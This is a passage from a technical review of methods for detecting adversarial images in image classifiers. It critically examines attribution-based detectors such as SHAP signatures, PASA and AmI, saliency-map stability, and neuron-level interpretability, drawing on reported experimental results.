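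The tests used 17,334 CIFAR-10 images and 19,589 handwritten digits, slightly over half of them clean and the rest made with many attack methods. The detector's AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on the digits. Fidel and colleagues then removed one attack at a time from the training data and tested the detector on that attack. The AUCs hardly changed, at 0.965 and 0.973. This is better evidence of transfer to new attacks than training on one attack and testing on five, but the detector was still trained on a wide range of similar attacks.

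The advantage of SHAP itself is less certain. For a fixed network and fixed reference data, the 64 activations of the penultimate layer determine all 640 SHAP values, so these values cannot contain information about the image that the activations lack. They may still make that information easier to learn from. Comparing this detector with one trained directly on the 64 activations would show how much SHAP adds.

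Fidel and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work, saying they would be difficult because the computation of SHAP values is not differentiable. This may be less of an obstacle than they suggest, because only one layer of weights separates the penultimate layer from the logits. If the SHAP values explain the logits, each value is a neuron's weight for a class times the difference between the neuron's activation and its average activation, which an attacker can easily differentiate.

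### Masking the pixels with the highest scores

In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) argue that a wrong answer depends on a small number of pixels with high attribution scores, while a right answer depends on more pixels. They compute Integrated Gradients, black out the pixels with the highest positive scores and run the model again. If the label changes, they treat the image as adversarial. The method needs no training on attacks.

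Masking the 20% of pixels with the highest attribution changed the label of 53% to 72% of adversarial handwritten digits, depending on the attack, but also of 19% of clean ones. On ImageNet, Jha and colleagues masked only the top 0.4%, about 200 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. This changed the label of 97% of Carlini-Wagner images, 95% of DeepFool images, 71% to 76% of PGD and FGSM images, and 33% of clean images. A detector that flags a third of clean images is of little practical use, and masking only 0.1% of the pixels still changed the label of 18% of clean images.

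The pattern across attacks suggests a simpler explanation than concentrated attribution. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool tend to stop just past a class boundary, so almost any disturbance may push the image back across it. Masking the same number of randomly chosen pixels would show whether the masked pixels' high attribution scores matter.

The method is much more convincing for patches, which are visible stickers that an attacker places in a picture. Jha and colleagues applied patches to 1,000 ImageNet pictures. A banana patch fooled the Inception V3 network on 347 of them, a toaster patch on 376 and a baseball patch on 747. Masking 0.4% of the pixels changed the label in 98% to nearly 100% of the successful attacks. Most of the masked pixels lay inside the patch, as expected when a small region causes the error. However, the method still has a 33% false positive rate on clean pictures.

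Jha and colleagues also prove that if masking any subset of the top pixels changes the label, masking all of them does too, so one test can replace testing every subset. The proof assumes that the model responds monotonically as pixels with positive scores are added or removed. Real networks may not, because a pixel's contribution can depend on which other pixels are visible.

### Adding and removing noise

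Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, disturb the whole image instead. Their detector adds random noise to an image x to obtain x′, and then measures how far the logits Z and the Integrated Gradients scores move:

δ₁ = Σⱼ |Zⱼ(x′) − Zⱼ(x)|,  δ₂ = Σᵢ |IGᵢ(x′) − IGᵢ(x)|

The thresholds for both measurements come from clean images alone, so Bhusal and colleagues call PASA unsupervised. However, they chose the noise level for each dataset by trying several on adversarial images and keeping the best. They also describe the decision rule inconsistently, saying in one place that the detector flags an image if either measurement fails its threshold and in another that it does so only if both fail. With each threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the combined rate would be between 1% and 2% under the first rule and at most 1% under the second.

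The tests used 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images per attack, with new samples drawn ten times. For comparison, Bhusal and colleagues implemented single-layer ML-LOO with Integrated Gradients in place of leave-one-out. The table shows AUCs for PGD and BIM with a budget of 8/255 and for Carlini-Wagner with a limit of 0.15.

| Data and network | Attack | Interquartile range | PASA |
|---|---|---|---|
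| MNIST (handwritten digits) | PGD | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| | BIM | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGD | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| | BIM | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | PGD | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| | BIM | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 0.15 | 0.95 |

PASA detected stronger attacks better, and its AUC on the CIFAR-10 ResNet averaged 0.93 over all attacks and budgets. That average includes budgets of up to 64/255, a quarter of the full brightness range. At 8/255 and a 1% false positive rate, it caught 23% of FGSM attacks, 13% of PGD attacks and 3% of BIM attacks on that network. It also did poorly on attacks that limit the total length of the change instead of the largest change to a pixel, with an AUC of 0.59.

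The contribution of attribution varies. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, δ₂ alone was about as good as both measurements together, and on a VGG network δ₁ was the better of the two. On ImageNet the combination clearly beat either part. Bhusal and colleagues derive a close link between the two for a network with a single layer, where

IGᵢ(x) = [f(x) − f(u)] · wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ) / Σₖ wₖ(xₖ − uₖ)

Each pixel receives a fixed share of the change in output, so the scores change with the output. In deeper networks the scores depend less directly on the output, so δ₂ may add information.

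PASA is the only detector in this group tested against an adaptive attack. Bhusal and colleagues altered images to fool the CIFAR-10 ResNet, with a budget of 0.1, while keeping each Integrated Gradients map close to that of the clean original. The detector's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.75. It fell to 0.76 when the attack kept the logits close instead, and to 0.69 when it kept both close. Every image still fooled the classifier. The combined attack took about 28 seconds per image, compared with 0.065 seconds for ordinary PGD.

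Bhusal and colleagues call the remaining performance competitive and stress how hard it is to keep a wrong label together with the original's attribution map. But an attacker doesn't need to match that map, because the detector never sees the original. It would be enough for the attacked image to respond to noise as clean images usually do. An attack aimed directly at δ₁ and δ₂ would test this, so 0.69 is better read as an upper limit on PASA's performance against an informed attacker.

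Su, Yang and colleagues, in *Explanation-based Adversarial Detection with Noise Reduction*, take the opposite approach and remove noise. Their detector, EXPLAINER, computes the Shannon entropy of the attribution map, H = −Σ p log p, before and after denoising the image. It labels the image clean if the entropy falls and adversarial otherwise. Su and colleagues report detection rates of 98.8% to 99.9% for five attacks on handwritten digits, but these are hard to interpret without matching false positive rates. The rule also fits poorly with its rationale that clean maps hardly change when the image is denoised. If so, a tiny rise or fall in entropy decides whether a clean image is flagged.

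### Larger or smaller scores

The attribution pattern that distinguishes adversarial images from clean ones varies between studies. Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, computed SHAP values for 1,000 ImageNet images with Inception V3 and found smaller absolute values on adversarial images than on clean ones. They suggest that the network has too little "evidence" for its wrong answers. ML-LOO instead detects adversarial images by a wider spread of scores, and scores spread widely around zero would normally have larger absolute values.

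In *SoK*, Bhusal and colleagues used the median absolute deviation of attribution scores to detect PGD attacks, but the direction of the test differed between two setups. They flagged images with a value above 0.011 for MNIST with a LeNet, and below 0.75 for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. The scores were probably plain gradients, since they show that gradients separate clean from adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and that Integrated Gradients does not. They found more reversals when they retested the interquartile range in *PASA*.

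| Study | Data | Attack | Measure | Adversarial images have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, *ML-LOO* | CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | Interquartile range, leave-one-out | larger values |
| Saito and Wang | ImageNet | BIM | Absolute SHAP values | smaller values |
| Bhusal and colleagues, *SoK* | MNIST | PGD | Median absolute deviation, probably gradients | larger values |
| Bhusal and colleagues, *SoK* | CIFAR-10 | PGD | Median absolute deviation, probably gradients | smaller values |
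| Bhusal and colleagues, *PASA* | MNIST | PGD | Interquartile range, Integrated Gradients | larger values |
| Bhusal and colleagues, *PASA* | ImageNet | BIM, Carlini-Wagner | Interquartile range, Integrated Gradients | smaller values |

These results could all be correct, because the conflict may come partly from the choice of measure. In the four-pixel model, with black as the baseline, the formula for a single layer gives Integrated Gradients scores of 0.197, 0.148, 0.099 and 0.049 for the clean image, and −0.146, −0.024, 0.097 and 0.218 for the weak attack. The interquartile range rises from 0.099 to 0.243, but the average absolute value falls slightly, from 0.123 to 0.121. Whether the attack appears to enlarge or shrink the scores therefore depends on whether one measures their spread or their absolute size.

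The spread of leave-one-out scores also depends on the strength of the attack. In the four-pixel model, the weak attack increases the spread twelvefold and the strong attack leaves it unchanged. An even stronger attack, which made the model more confident than it was about the clean image, would reduce the spread below the clean value. This fits the wide spread in ML-LOO's Carlini-Wagner images and could explain why PGD images on CIFAR-10 fell below the threshold in *SoK*. It does not explain why Carlini-Wagner attacks on ImageNet gave a smaller spread in the *PASA* tests, even though Bhusal and colleagues set that attack to stop as soon as the label changed.

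About four fifths of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. If the reference value is also black, masking a black pixel changes nothing, so its leave-one-out score is exactly 0. Its Integrated Gradients score is also 0. The 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores are therefore both 0 for most clean digits. An attack that slightly brightens the background gives many of these pixels nonzero scores, which raises the interquartile range even if the digit's own contributions stay the same. Some of the near-perfect results on MNIST may therefore reflect a background that is no longer black, which a detector could check without an attribution map.

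The most puzzling reversal is between PGD and BIM, which are almost the same attack. In the *PASA* tests, PGD ran for 40 steps from a random start and BIM for 10 steps from the clean image. On the ImageNet ResNet, the interquartile range had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.75 against PGD but 0.15 to 0.18 against BIM, depending on the budget. MagNet, which uses no attribution and flags images that a denoising network reconstructs poorly, had an AUC of 0.04 against the same BIM images. Two unrelated detectors thus tended to score these images as more ordinary than clean ones, and one possible cause is a difference in how the images were prepared. Saito and Wang, who found smaller SHAP values, also used BIM on ImageNet.

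PASA's own results also differ in direction between datasets. On MNIST, noise moved the logits and attributions of adversarial images more than those of clean ones, but on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it moved them less. To explain this, Bhusal and colleagues argue that clean photographs lie near class boundaries, where noise easily changes the output, while strong attacks carry an image far beyond the boundary into a region where noise has little effect. For digits, they argue, clean images are stable and attacked ones are not. They illustrate the difference with t-SNE maps, which are weak evidence for distances. However, they also found that larger attack budgets made CIFAR-10 images less sensitive to noise, which supports their claim about strong attacks.

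For a detector with a fixed threshold, a reversed signal is worse than a weak one. An AUC of 0.15 would become 0.85 if the defender flagged low values instead of high ones, but the same change would turn PGD's 0.75 into 0.25, so the defender would have to know which attack to expect. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low values would help if adversarial scores lie outside the clean range, but it would cause more false alarms or require stricter thresholds on each side.

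A trained detector learns the direction from examples, which helps explain why it does so well when the training and test attacks match. Saito and Wang trained two standard classifiers on the SHAP values of 10,000 pairs of clean and adversarial images, holding back a fifth for testing. Their random forest was at least 99.81% accurate on three variants of BIM, which implies a false positive rate of at most 0.4%. They tested no other attack and no adaptive one. BIM and PGD behaved so differently in the *PASA* tests that even training on one and testing on the other would be informative.

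The *SoK* results show that a fixed threshold can need a lot of tuning. With the median absolute deviation, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) was 82.89% on MNIST and 99.63% on CIFAR-10, and the true positive rates were 82.36% and 93.50%. If clean and adversarial images were equally numerous, the false positive rates were about 17% and 0.3%. A scaled interquartile range did better on MNIST and worse on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues chose the measures and cut-offs after looking at the distributions, and conclude that each dataset needs its own.

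### Attribution in work from 2025 and 2026

Research on explanation-based detection continues, for instance in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025). Recent papers also use attribution for other tasks. Yang and colleagues apply SHAP to FeatureLens, the detector based on 51 image statistics, rather than to the classifier under attack. The SHAP values show which statistics led to an alarm, and those describing frequency content and brightness gradients mattered most. They used the importance scores to cut the number of statistics to 37. This makes the detector easier to inspect, but the evidence of an attack still comes from the image statistics.

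*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) derives a minimum number of altered features that must appear among the e features with the highest importance scores when an attacker changes at most T features and flips the result. The guarantee applies to a classifier that takes a vote among many predictions, each based on a small random group of the input's features. Only predictions from groups that contain an altered feature can change, so the new label must win because of those groups. The altered features therefore receive high importance scores for that label.

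This proves the intuition behind the masking test, but only for a particular kind of classifier and attack. A patch or an attack on a few pixels fits the assumption that T is small, while PGD usually changes nearly every pixel. The guarantee also assumes that the attack has succeeded. Every clean image has e highest-scoring features too, so an analyst can use the list to decide where to look once an attack is suspected, but not to detect the attack in the first place. Gradient-based maps of ordinary networks have no comparable protection, since *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises constructions in which a tiny alteration changes the map drastically but leaves the prediction almost the same.

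## Tests of whether attribution maps can serve as evidence

A detector that uses attribution maps works only if the map and the model's answer usually change together. A small alteration to an image can change both, only the map, only the answer, or neither.

| | Map stays similar | Map changes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stays the same | No attack, no alarm | False alarm |
| Answer changes | Missed attack | Detected attack |

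Researchers have built attacks that change a model's explanation but not its prediction, and attacks that do the reverse. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, lists attacks of the first kind, and *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) cites both. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) reports that an attacker can make a time series classifier output a chosen wrong label while the explanation still fits the original class.

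### Why the map and the answer can come apart

Many image networks use the ReLU function, max(0, t), between their layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the output of such a network as piecewise linear and its gradient map as piecewise constant. The linear pieces join without gaps, so a tiny change to the image changes the output only slightly, but the gradient can jump if the change crosses the border between two pieces.

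A function with a single input is enough to show both failures:

f(x) = x − 2·max(0, x − 1)

The slope of f is 1 below x = 1 and −1 above. Suppose the model answers "cat" when f(x) is positive and "dog" when it is negative.

| x | f(x) | Answer | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.01 | dog | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | cat | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | cat | 1 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | cat | −1 |

The step from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the answer but not the slope, while the equally long step from 0.99 to 1.01 reverses the slope and ends at the same output. Some saliency maps would hide this reversal because they show only the size of the slope, but in real networks the size can jump too. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 0.99 at both 0.99 and 1.01, because it averages the slope over the whole path from the baseline.

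The taxonomy in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a general result for gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and Grad-CAM. For typical images, published constructions find a change of size at most ε that moves the output by at most an amount proportional to ε but moves the map by at least C. According to the taxonomy, C can be arbitrarily large, but this cannot be true of plain gradients in one fixed network, because the network has finitely many linear pieces and therefore a largest possible jump in the gradient.

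Smooth networks are better behaved. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, consider a model with one layer, f(x) = H(w·x), and derive a limit on how far its gradient map can move:

‖map(x′) − map(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

H″ is the curvature of H, the rate at which its slope changes. ReLU's slope jumps at its corner, so the formula gives no finite limit for ReLU.

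### How far maps move on real photographs

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, measured such changes on ImageNet photographs that they had altered to change the map but not the model's answer. They tested a ResNet-18 and ViT-B16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They divided the total absolute difference between the two maps by the total of the original map, so the change can exceed 100%. The table shows results for one of their milder settings, including the average change, in percentage points, in the model's confidence in its original answer. DeepLIFT SHAP approximates Shapley values by comparing the image with several baselines.

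| Network | Attribution method | Altered photographs: map, confidence | Random noise: map, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Saliency | 69%, 3.3 | 58%, 1.3 |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 67%, 3.2 | 58%, 1.3 |
| ViT-B16 | Saliency | 85%, 2.1 | 49%, 0.7 |
| ViT-B16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 129%, 3.3 | 69%, 0.7 |

The noise column matters most for detection, because random noise changed the maps by half or more while hardly affecting the model's confidence. A large change in the map is therefore poor evidence that anyone attacked the image. Pesce and colleagues conclude that their alterations disturb maps more than noise does, which is mostly true at equal strength settings but not when the two have an equal effect on confidence. On ResNet-18, one noise setting changed the saliency map by 70.5% and the confidence by 2.9 points, while one deliberate alteration changed them by 65.9% and 3.0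 points.

### Comparison with maps that ignore the model

If an attribution map highlights a region, that region should have affected the model's score. Researchers can test this by deleting the region and checking whether the score changes more than when they delete a random region. They can also compare the map with one made without the model, such as a central blob or an outline of the image's edges.

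Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, applied all these controls to heatmaps for a detector of AI-generated photographs in product reviews. Because they studied synthetic images rather than adversarial ones, their work shows how to test a map but provides no evidence about detecting attacks. They blurred regions in the order each map ranked them and averaged the resulting drop in the detector's score. On 200 photographs that an AI tool had edited locally, 12 of 17 maps beat a random map. The five that did not were the centre and edge controls and three variants of Grad-CAM. On 60 fully generated images, eight maps beat the random one, and the centre control did worse than random.

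With an earlier version of the detector, no map did better than the random one on edited photographs. That version misclassified 96 of 100 of them as real, and its score barely moved whatever the researchers deleted, so there was almost nothing for the maps to explain. The same method can therefore pass with one model and fail with another. Attribution for adversarial images could fail in the same way when a strong attack pushes the class probability onto the flat part of its curve, as in the four-pixel example.

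The result can also depend on how the researcher deletes a region. With the earlier detector, Kuturin and colleagues found that filling regions with the average colour instead of blurring them reversed the sign of the result for a whole family of methods. They did not repeat this check on the later detector.

Checking whether a heatmap points to the right place is a weaker test. The edge control's strongest point fell inside the edited region in 65% of photographs, compared with 60.5% for the best attribution method that produced a usable map for every photograph. Jha and colleagues found that most of the pixels they masked lay inside the adversarial patch, but patches also have sharp edges, so an edge map might have done nearly as well.

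### Random weights and random labels

Another control keeps the image the same and changes the model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes two such tests, introduced by Adebayo and colleagues. In one, the researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, for example layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. In the other, they train a second model on shuffled labels, so that it cannot learn what the classes look like. If the map barely changes in either test, it does not depend on what the model has learned.

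Some well-known methods fail the random-weight test. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that passes only positive signals back to the pixels, gives nearly the same map with random weights as with trained ones. Such maps can still look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies the test to a newer network, points out that an edge detector also produces coherent maps that have no connection to the model's decision.

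Whether a method passes can depend on how one compares the maps. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the outline of a bird stays visible in maps of gradients multiplied by the input, however many layers are randomised, whereas the taxonomy lists this method as passing. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes maps of a handwritten zero that, for most methods, look very similar whether the model learned from real or random labels. For some methods, numerical measures still distinguished maps that looked alike.

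A map that fails the test can still be useful for detection. If it mostly traces edges, it still depends on the image and may react to the texture that an attack adds. But the detector would then be using a property of the image, which it could measure without the network and with less computation.

The same control can be applied to a whole detector by computing the maps with random weights, retraining the detector on them, and measuring how much of its AUC remains. In images of handwritten digits, for example, the black background scores zero whatever the weights, so an attack that brightens it could be detected even with a random network. A high AUC there would not be evidence about the trained model's reasoning. The taxonomy also stresses that passing the random-weight test is necessary but not sufficient. A map can depend heavily on the weights and still look the same for clean and adversarial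 images.

### Instability as a sign of attack

The slope in the earlier example describes the function correctly. Raising the input increases the output just below x = 1 and decreases it just above. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument in general. When a small alteration changes the map but not the answer, the model may have reached the same answer in a different way, though critics usually blame the attribution method. With only two classes, even a model that reasoned at random would repeat its answer half the time.

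Ju and colleagues tested this on text, using a model whose reasoning they could partly observe. Its first stage selects about 20% of the words in a film review, and its second stage classifies the review from those words alone. They then searched for replacement words that kept the review's meaning and classification but changed the selection. When they replaced 10% of the words, the model based its classification on a completely different set of words for 31.8% of reviews, and when they replaced 20%, it did so for 50.5%. These figures come from a deliberate search, so they show that the selection can change this way but don't measure how often ordinary rewording would change it.

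If Ju and colleagues are right, an unstable map could help a detector because it may indicate that the model itself is unstable near the image. But clean images can also lie near a border between linear pieces, and the noise results on ImageNet suggest that unstable maps are common for ordinary photographs. Instability can therefore support detection only if maps of adversarial images are consistently more unstable, or consistently less unstable, than those of clean images. PASA's results went in opposite directions for digits and photographs, so the difference has to be established for each setting.

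### Maps of adversarially trained models

Ju and colleagues recommend testing attribution methods on models trained to resist attacks, whose reasoning should change less between similar inputs. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi found some evidence for this by comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks on small pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10, and ten ImageNet classes, using 1,000 test images per dataset. After adversarial training, maps changed less when random noise was added that left the network's answer unchanged. The maps were also sparser, meaning that fewer pixels held most of the total score. On CIFAR-10, the Gini index of the gradient maps rose from 0.49 to 0.68. This index is 0 when all pixels score equally and approaches 1 when one pixel holds the entire score.

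*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the sparsity. Within one linear piece, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' example of a single unit, an attacker who may change every pixel by up to ε can move the output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Training against such attacks therefore favours a small sum. Suppose two classes differ by 2 in one pixel and by 1 in another, and a linear model must separate their scores by 2. The smallest sum comes from a slope of 1 on the first pixel and 0 on the second. If the attacker is instead limited by the Euclidean length of the change, the best slopes are 0.8 and 0.4, so both pixels appear in the map.

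Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, as the numbers of images and units grow and the perturbation budget shrinks to zero. The proof covers a close variant of adversarial training. Their experiments with deeper networks are consistent with the result. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training with larger budgets gave smaller and sparser gradients, and even a small budget had this effect with little loss of accuracy. Training against attacks of limited Euclidean length did not make the maps sparser by a measure that ignores their overall size.

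If a detector's threshold on the size or spread of attribution scores was set on an ordinary network, it will probably be wrong for an adversarially trained one. Steadier maps of clean images could also reduce false alarms. However, smaller slopes can still change sign, and the stability tests used random noise instead of successful attacks. If attacks also change the maps less, the detector may lose as much signal as noise.

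Another result from Bhusal and colleagues suggests that adversarial training can weaken the link between the map and the output. They measured the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the logits, and adversarial training raised it for both gradients and Integrated Gradients on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the ratio for gradients rose from 2.33 to 2.55. The ratio can rise even if the maps become steadier. For example, if the change in the map halves while the change in the logits falls to a third, the ratio rises by half.

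Some training methods can make attacks harder to detect from attribution maps. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, penalise a network whenever the Grad-CAM map of an attacked image differs from that of its clean original. The penalty is meant to make both the answer and the explanation more stable, but where it succeeds, it removes the difference a detector would look for. They also warn that a stable map can rest on misleading features, so stability alone doesn't make a map trustworthy.

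Separate detection tests are needed to establish whether attacks that still succeed against adversarially trained networks leave unusual attribution maps. Zizzo and colleagues found that adversarial training does not remove every internal sign of attack, but their detector used nearest neighbours rather than attribution maps.

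## Experiments and case studies on neurons with a recognisable meaning

Attribution maps show which parts of an image a network's answer depends on, but not what the network responds to in those parts. To find that out, researchers look for neurons with a recognisable meaning, such as one that responds to wheels. If a network labelled a picture "car" while all its neurons for car parts stayed inactive, an analyst would have reason to suspect an attack. This check works only if the neurons' labels are right and still hold for attacked images.

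### Labelling neurons by overlap with image regions

In a convolutional network, researchers usually treat a whole feature map as one neuron, because a single filter computes all of its activations. A method called network dissection labels these neurons with the help of photographs in which people have outlined concepts such as "lamp", "orange" or "beach". Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, give the calculation. It enlarges the feature map of neuron k to the size of image x and keeps the pixels where the activation is in the neuron's top 5% for the whole dataset. If Mₖ(x) is this region and L꜀(x) is the region that people outlined as concept c, then

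IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a neuron's regions cover 100 pixels, the outlined lamps cover 80, and 30 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 30/150, or 0.2. The neuron gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their area.

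*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that single neurons match human concepts better than directions in an equally powerful random basis. This partly answers the objection to single neurons from Szegedy and colleagues, who looked at images rather than measuring overlap pixel by pixel.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) questions how closely individual neurons match human concepts. Even the best published examples overlap with their concept by no more than 30%. In a ResNet, only a small fraction of neurons exceed 4% overlap with any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any neuron. Overlap also doesn't show that the network uses the neuron to recognise the concept. The paper predicts that removing all 37 "airplane" neurons from a ResNet would only slightly weaken its ability to recognise airplanes.

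### Which concept neurons an attack changes

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) also applies network dissection to adversarial attacks, but Xu and colleagues tested statistically which neurons an attack disturbs. They attacked the outlined photographs with PGD and measured how much each neuron's region changed in a ResNet-152:

v(k) = average over all pairs of ‖Mₖ(x) − Mₖ(x′)‖

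They then tested whether the most sensitive neurons overlapped with human concepts more than randomly chosen neurons did. At four depths and for groups of 10 to 100 neurons, the difference was significant at the 5% level in most cases, and clearer in the deeper layers. Most of the 100 most sensitive neurons had a recognisable meaning. Repeating the comparison with random noise of equal size would show whether these neurons are sensitive to attacks in particular or to any change to the image.

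When an attack made the network classify a table lamp as a "studio couch", a "lamp" neuron in a deep layer responded less and a "sofa" neuron responded more. When another attack made it classify an airliner as a "seashore", an "airplane" neuron responded less and a "beach" neuron responded more. In an early layer, an "orange" neuron also responded less to the altered lamp. An early "blue" neuron, however, responded to both versions of the airliner, which makes sense because sky and sea are both blue.

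Xu and colleagues found the same double effect in the pixels. They undid the attack in one small square of the image at a time and recorded how far the logit of the true class rose (d₀) and how far the logit of the attacker's class fell (dₜ). The ratio

r = log₂(dₜ / d₀)

is above 1 if the change in that square mainly promotes the wrong class, and below −1 if it mainly suppresses the right one. If undoing the change lowers the wrong class by 4 and raises the right class by 1, r is 2.

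These results explain attacks well, but they are less useful for detection because a clean picture of a beach would also activate the "beach" neuron. Without the original picture, an analyst could notice the attack only if the "airplane" neuron also stayed partly active, a mixture like the one Fidel and colleagues saw in their SHAP signatures. *Concept-SAE* (2025), which measures shifts in concept scores layer by layer, also compares attacked images with their originals.

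The labels given to neurons may not hold for attacked images. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) collected the 500 clean and 5,000 adversarial images that most strongly activated each neuron in a late layer of a VGG-16 network. One neuron's clean images all showed the heads of birds. Its adversarial images showed many kinds of objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds, and the neuron did not respond to adversarial images that really contained birds. On attacked images, its activation therefore followed the network's prediction rather than what the image showed.

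### Finding witness neurons by swapping noses

The best-known detector based on meaningful neurons starts from nearly the opposite idea. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, argue that attacks work mainly through neurons that have no meaning for people. A face recognition network ought to identify a person by features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. An attack hardly changes these, so the wrong answer must depend on something else. Their detector, AmI, looks for the neurons that represent each facial feature and checks whether the network's answer survives when those neurons count for more. For the nose, it works as follows:

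1. Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses. In each layer, keep the neurons whose activation changes by more than the layer's median change.
2. Copy the original nose onto other people's faces. Keep the neurons whose activation changes by no more than the median.
3. Take the neurons that pass both tests. These are the witness neurons for the nose.
4. After doing the same for each eye and the mouth, make a second version of the network that strengthens all witness neurons and weakens the others.
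5. Run every new image through both versions and flag it if they name different people.

Five invented neurons in one layer show why AmI needs both tests.

| Neuron | Change when only the nose is swapped | Change when everything else is swapped | Witness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | yes |
| B | 8 | 9 | no |
| C | 5 | 5 | no |
| D | 2 | 2 | no |
| E | 1 | 7 | no |

The median is 5 in both columns. A and B pass the first test, but B reacts to any change in the face. A, C and D pass the second, but D hardly reacts to anything. Only A passes both. The first test checks that the neuron changes whenever the nose changes. The second checks that the neuron stays the same whenever the nose does, which is equivalent to checking that the neuron changes only when the nose changes.

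Tao and colleagues needed only 10 photographs for this, in which a program outlined the facial features and people labelled them. They replaced noses with other people's noses rather than a blank rectangle because a face recognition network has to distinguish between noses, not detect whether a face has one.

Each test compares neurons with the layer's median, so about half of them pass it even if the layer contains no information about noses. If the two tests were independent, about a quarter of the neurons would pass both by chance, or 128 in a layer of 512. No layer of that size had more than 19, so neurons that react strongly to one kind of swap evidently tend to react strongly to the other. In total, 72 of 13,888 neurons were witnesses for the nose, and 48 of those were in the fourth of the network's five convolutional blocks.

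Tao and colleagues checked the witnesses by training a small classifier to predict from the witnesses' activations whether a photograph showed a given feature. On photographs from the same dataset as its training images, it was right 98.5% of the time for noses and 94% for left eyes. A classifier that used all 4,096 activations of a late layer reached 95.5% and 83%. The witnesses clearly carry information about these features. But the test measures whether a feature is present, and Tao and colleagues themselves argue that face recognition should not depend on that.

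### From witness neurons to a detector

AmI weakens a non-witness neuron if its activation v is larger than μ, the mean activation of the witnesses in the same layer:

v′ = exp(−(v − μ) / (α·σ)) · v

It strengthens every witness neuron by

v′ = ε·v + (1 − exp(−(v − min) / (β·σ))) · v

where σ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations and min their smallest value. The published settings are α = 100, β = 60 and ε = 1.15. With these, a witness three standard deviations above the minimum grows by 20%, and a non-witness three standard deviations above the mean shrinks by 3%. The changes add up from layer to layer. In the pooling layers, AmI also trims the edges of the non-witness feature maps and stretches the rest back to full size, for instance from 28 by 28 values to 24 by 24 and back.

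Tao and colleagues tested AmI on VGG-Face, a widely used face recognition network, with seven kinds of attack, including a visible patch and a printed pair of glasses. Five of the attacks had two targets each, making 12 tests of 100 adversarial images. AmI detected 94% on average, with 9.91% false positives. Feature squeezing, which compares the network's outputs before and after reducing an image's colour depth and smoothing it, detected 55%, with 23.3% false positives. The table also includes results for reduced versions of AmI.

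| Version | Average detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full AmI | 94% | 9.91% |
| Neurons from the first test only | 95% | 20.41% |
| Neurons from the second test only | 90% | 30.61% |
| Weakening only | 89% | 7.87% |
| Strengthening only | 58% | 2.33% |
| Without the nose witnesses | 93% | 27.41% |

Requiring both tests cuts false positives by at least half. Leaving out the nose witnesses nearly triples the false positives, which suggests that these neurons help the network recognise clean faces. But weakening alone does almost as well as the full method, and it includes trimming and stretching the feature maps, a step unrelated to any part of the face. Many attacks are fragile, so this resizing may be enough to disrupt them. Repeating the experiment with the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much the result depends on the witnesses' meaning.

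Even at face value, fewer than 1% of AmI's alarms would be correct if one image in a thousand were adversarial.

### The dispute over AmI

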